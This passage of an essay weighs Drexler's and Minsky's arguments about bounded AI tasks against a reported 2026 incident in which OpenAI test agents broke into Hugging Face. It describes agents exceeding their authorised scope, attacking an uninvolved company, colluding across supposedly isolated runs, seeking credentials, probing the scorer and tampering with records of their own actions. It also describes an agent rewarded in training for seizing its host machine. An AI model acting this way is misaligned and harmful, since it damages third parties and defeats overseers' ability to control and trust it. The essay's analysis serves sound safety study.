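On the ordinary task, training would remove the plan to acquire computers, as Drexler says. On the impossible task, it would favour the break-in, which scores higher than either an honest attempt or giving up at once for zero. A 50-point penalty for breaking into other systems would make giving up the best choice. Optimisation removes planning that doesn't help with the task, but Minsky pointed out that planning far outside a task can help with it. In that case, only the penalty for side effects counts against such planning.

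AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence for Drexler's argument about optimisation. Training didn't have to remove plans about the outside world, because the program never had the information to form them. A language model has that information from the start, and developers keep it so that one general model can do many jobs. Drexler suggests that developers could use a broadly trained system to produce compact ones that keep the useful skills but lack dangerous knowledge and goals. That would restore some of the bounds a Go program has, but it would also give up some of the flexibility that makes general models attractive.

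Drexler himself gives an example in which the conditions fail. A reinforcement learning system with open internet access might crash a power grid to profit from falling shares. Its reward is as easy to measure as the score of a game, and the danger comes from the actions available to it. He adds that accidents and abuse remain possible even when there are ways to control a system, since developers may not use them.

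### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a short piece of data, which serves as proof of success. According to OpenAI, the test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the public internet, and the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The task was meant to be bounded, with one program to attack, one permitted way in and a limited budget.

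The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Between July 11 and 13, they took over parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until July 19.

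Many of the agents had tasks that were apparently impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents had found a way to produce the required data without using the permitted flaw. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the data. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

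Both motives were common. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It also found that 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share, which is close to the resource-seeking that Bostrom predicted. These numbers are rough because METR relied on AI agents to classify the records and had little time to check the classifications. It also had no access to the main model, and its inquiry covered only part of the activity.

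The agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One agent's reasoning included the words "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that such reservations very rarely limited what the agents did.

The agents shared at most one of the bounds that contained AlphaGo Zero, which was fixed weights, since running a test does not normally retrain a model. Their knowledge still accumulated. METR describes an agent that passed its notes to a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent went on to coordinate the work of hundreds of others. Ending each run did not stop the accumulation either, because the messages remained for agents that were still running.

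### The means or the boundaries

For someone who shares Minsky's worry, the incident shows that limiting an AI's task does not limit how it pursues that task. Hundreds of agents trying to pass a test attacked a company that had no part in it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is true if the goals are what OpenAI wanted to measure, but the agents were still mostly trying to pass the test.

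OpenAI's account of the models' training supports this reading. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and training rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Optimisation had strengthened behaviour outside the task because that behaviour earned reward.

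AlphaGo Zero's training also strengthened whatever led to wins, but it could win only by making legal moves. Even in Go, learning from results can produce wins that nobody intended. The first program trained to beat KataGo won by getting it to pass too early, but this did no harm outside the game.

The agents also pursued goals beyond their own tasks. METR found that some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the others. An agent concerned only with its own score would gain nothing from this. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from training models to work together through an official tool. If so, neither a narrow instruction nor a narrow reward was enough to keep the agents on one task.

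Drexler's defenders can answer that the boundaries he called for were missing. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded effects outside the task instead of penalizing them. The company also let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and it found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they could work. Agents that were supposed to be separate could reach one another, and eventually the internet, through a shared service in the test environment. In 2019, Drexler warned about much the same combination of reinforcement learning and access to the outside world.

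People had also seen the boundaries fail before the break-in. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In May, agents used the shared service to leave messages for each other. In late June, staff traced a monitoring alarm to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness it had found, and resumed the tests on July 7.

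After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence that the instructions and software mattered as well as the task. But the figure comes from the company responsible, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If the number of attackers had fallen from 700 to seven, one of the seven might still have found a way in and told the others.

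The missing boundaries seem to me the better explanation of why the break-in happened, but the explanation is less reassuring than it sounds.

Drexler proposes penalizing a system for unintended effects, which works only if someone notices them. With the invented numbers above, a 50-point penalty for a break-in that developers detect one time in 20 would take away 2.5 points on average. The break-in would still be worth 2.5 points, slightly better than giving up.

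OpenAI's agents expected a penalty for using the wrong method, and many responded by looking for ways to deceive the scorer. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. A Go program can't do anything similar, because no move changes the rule that decides who won. A system with tools might be able to reach the software that scores it, so developers have to protect the scorer as well as the outside world.

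Tighter limits on time and computing would also make systems give up on some hard problems they could have solved legitimately. OpenAI regards persistence as crucial for complex tasks. Competitors would then have the reason Gwern describes to drop the limits.

The incident is not evidence of what a larger Go program would do, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had read about computers and could run commands on them, while AlphaGo Zero had seen only Go positions. It also doesn't show which of AlphaGo Zero's bounds mattered most, because the agents lacked nearly all of them at once. A more informative experiment would place a language-model agent in a sealed copy of an ordinary computer system and ask it to win at chess, with the same reward for winning that AlphaZero had. Researchers could then remove the command line, the stored notes and the extra time one by one, and see when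 the agent stopped looking for ways to win other than by playing chess.
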